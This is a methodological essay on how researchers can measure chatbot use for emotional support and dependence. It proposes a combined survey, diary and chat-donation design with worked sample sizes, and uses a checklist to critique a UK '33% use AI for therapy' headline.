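**How often do they do it?** Telemetry linked to accounts is best here, because people remember frequency badly. Surveys still show how much the choice of period matters. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily, which is about 8% and 1% of the whole age group.

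Recruitment can distort estimates of frequency as badly as estimates of prevalence. Bernaerts and colleagues asked Belgian psychology students, who took part for course credit, whether they used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 73 who did, 10% used them at least weekly, compared with 43% of the 276 users the team recruited through LinkedIn, newspapers and lectures. People who answer a public call about a habit tend to do it more often. A diary kept by a random sample of users is the best check on telemetry, since it also records conversations on other services.

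Two people who each have ten emotional conversations a month with a chatbot may still differ in how intensely they use it, meaning how much they disclose and how much the chatbot means to them. Donated chat histories joined to a survey can show both. Donors may be unusual, but this can be checked against the provider's figures for all users. If 20% of donors have more than half of their conversations about emotional matters, but only 5% of the service's users do, the donors' results should not be generalised to all users.

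To find out who is at risk of emotional dependence, researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before dependence develops. One-off samples give contradictory profiles. Most of the users Bernaerts and colleagues recruited were women, but in a US survey they cite, people who used language models for mental health were more likely to be male. They suspect that mental health studies attract more women. A one-off survey also can't show whether distress came before heavy use. The best check is dated chat histories from participants who agree to share them, which can show which changed first.

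The best way to measure what changed after an update is to compare the provider's logs from before and after it, particularly if some users get the update a few weeks later than others and can serve as a comparison group. The measure has to be something that users do. When OpenAI announced that an update had cut undesired responses by 65–80%, it was describing ChatGPT's replies, which doesn't show whether users' attachment changed.

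Logs don't cover people after they leave, so the best check is a diary or repeated survey that began before the change. A survey that starts afterwards has no baseline. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports that 79% of the participants who used general-purpose AI for support did so at least weekly. They may have turned to it because Ash was withdrawn, or they may have always used both. Forum posts are also useful as an early warning and a guide to what researchers should ask.

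### A combined design

No single method answers all five questions, but a survey, a diary and optional chat donation can use the same sample. The sizes below are based on Pew's percentages for American adults, and the other rates are assumptions.

The design starts with a survey of 5,000 adults from a probability panel. About 2,450 of them would use chatbots, and about 500, or 10% of the sample, would use them for emotional support or advice. The margin of error on that 10% would be about one percentage point after weighting. Suppose 100 of those 500 do so every day.

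The researchers then invite 400 people to keep a four-week diary. They ask all 100 daily emotional users, 200 of the other 400 emotional users, and 100 of the 1,950 chatbot users who reported no emotional use. If 60% of each group finish, that gives 60, 120 and 60 diaries.

Because daily users are over-represented, the results need to be weighted to match the survey. Suppose that 18 of the 60 daily users (30%) and 6 of the 120 others (5%) show signs of dependence, such as distress during an outage or failed attempts to stop. Dividing 24 by 180 gives 13% of emotional users, which is too high. Applying the two rates to the survey's 100 daily users and 400 other emotional users gives 30 and 20 people, or 10% of the 500 emotional users. Those 50 people are 1% of all adults surveyed, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

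The extra daily users do little to reduce that overall margin, but they help describe the group that worries people most. If the researchers had invited 300 emotional users without oversampling daily users, only 36 daily users would have finished instead of 60, too few for comparisons such as between those who live alone and those who don't.

The 60 diaries from people who reported no emotional use are the only way to check whether the survey missed anyone. If three of them record a conversation for comfort or advice, the same rate among all 1,950 would add about 98 people and raise the estimate from 10% of adults to 12%. An estimate based on three cases is very rough, and the true increase could be anywhere from about half a percentage point to five points.

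The researchers ask all 2,450 chatbot users to donate chat data after the diaries end, so that the request doesn't make people guarded while they are still reporting. If a quarter agree, about the rate in earlier studies, the researchers will get roughly 610 histories, including about 120 from people who reported emotional use. Software on the donor's own computer labels the conversations and produces a table of totals, which the donor reviews before sending anything. Willing donors can also share a few full conversations so that people can check the labels.

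The survey should have asked respondents to count their emotional conversations on one named service over seven days, a test that earlier studies lacked. Comparing these counts with the donated totals for the same days would show how far people under-report or over-report. Because everyone who refused to donate data has answered the survey, the researchers can see how refusers differ from donors, at least on the questions it asked.

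If the budget is smaller, the diary should be cut before the survey. With 1,000 adults instead of 5,000, the survey would find only about 20 daily emotional users, and a diary study that 12 people finished could not show much about how common anything is. At either size, the design misses children and people who never join survey panels. It also can't measure anything as rare as the heightened attachment OpenAI estimated, which only about four of the 2,450 chatbot users in the larger survey would show.

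### Judging a published figure

These questions apply to any published figure, whatever the method behind it.

1. Does it count people, accounts, conversations, messages or mentions?
2. What is the percentage a share of: all adults, chatbot users, or users of one app?
3. Which behaviour did the question or the classifier's prompt describe?
4. Over what period, and how often?
5. How did people get into the sample, and who refused or left?
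6. How did anyone check the answers or labels, and what would the method show if the true figure were zero?
7. Who produced the figure, and does a method with different weaknesses give a similar one?

eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* makes a good test. The figure comes from the AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people, so the 33% is a share of people, which is what the headline implies. The survey covered adults, so "citizens" is loose but does little harm.

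It is wrong to describe the 33% as people using AI for therapy, because the question covered companionship, emotional support and social interaction. According to AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*, voice assistants such as Alexa were the second most common choice after general-purpose chatbots. The 33% could therefore include a man who chats to Alexa while he cooks, which few people would call therapy.

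The phrase "now use" is also misleading, because the question covered the past year. Only 4% used AI this way every day. The article also refers to "the scale of AI emotional dependency", but the survey's figures for use don't measure dependency.

The sample is harder to judge because the Institute calls it census-representative without explaining how it recruited people. Nobody compared the answers with chat logs, and careless answers distort estimates of rare behaviours most, so they would have little effect on the 33% figure but could considerably distort the 4%.

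The Institute is a government body and does not sell chatbots. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a similar figure, 37%, from a second British poll. This is weak confirmation, because both are surveys and could share the same faults, and the charity asked about mental health support, which is a different behaviour. Pew found 10% among American adults using a narrower question and a probability panel, which suggests that a stricter British survey would find far fewer than a third.

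An accurate headline would be "A third of UK adults surveyed had used AI for company, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily".
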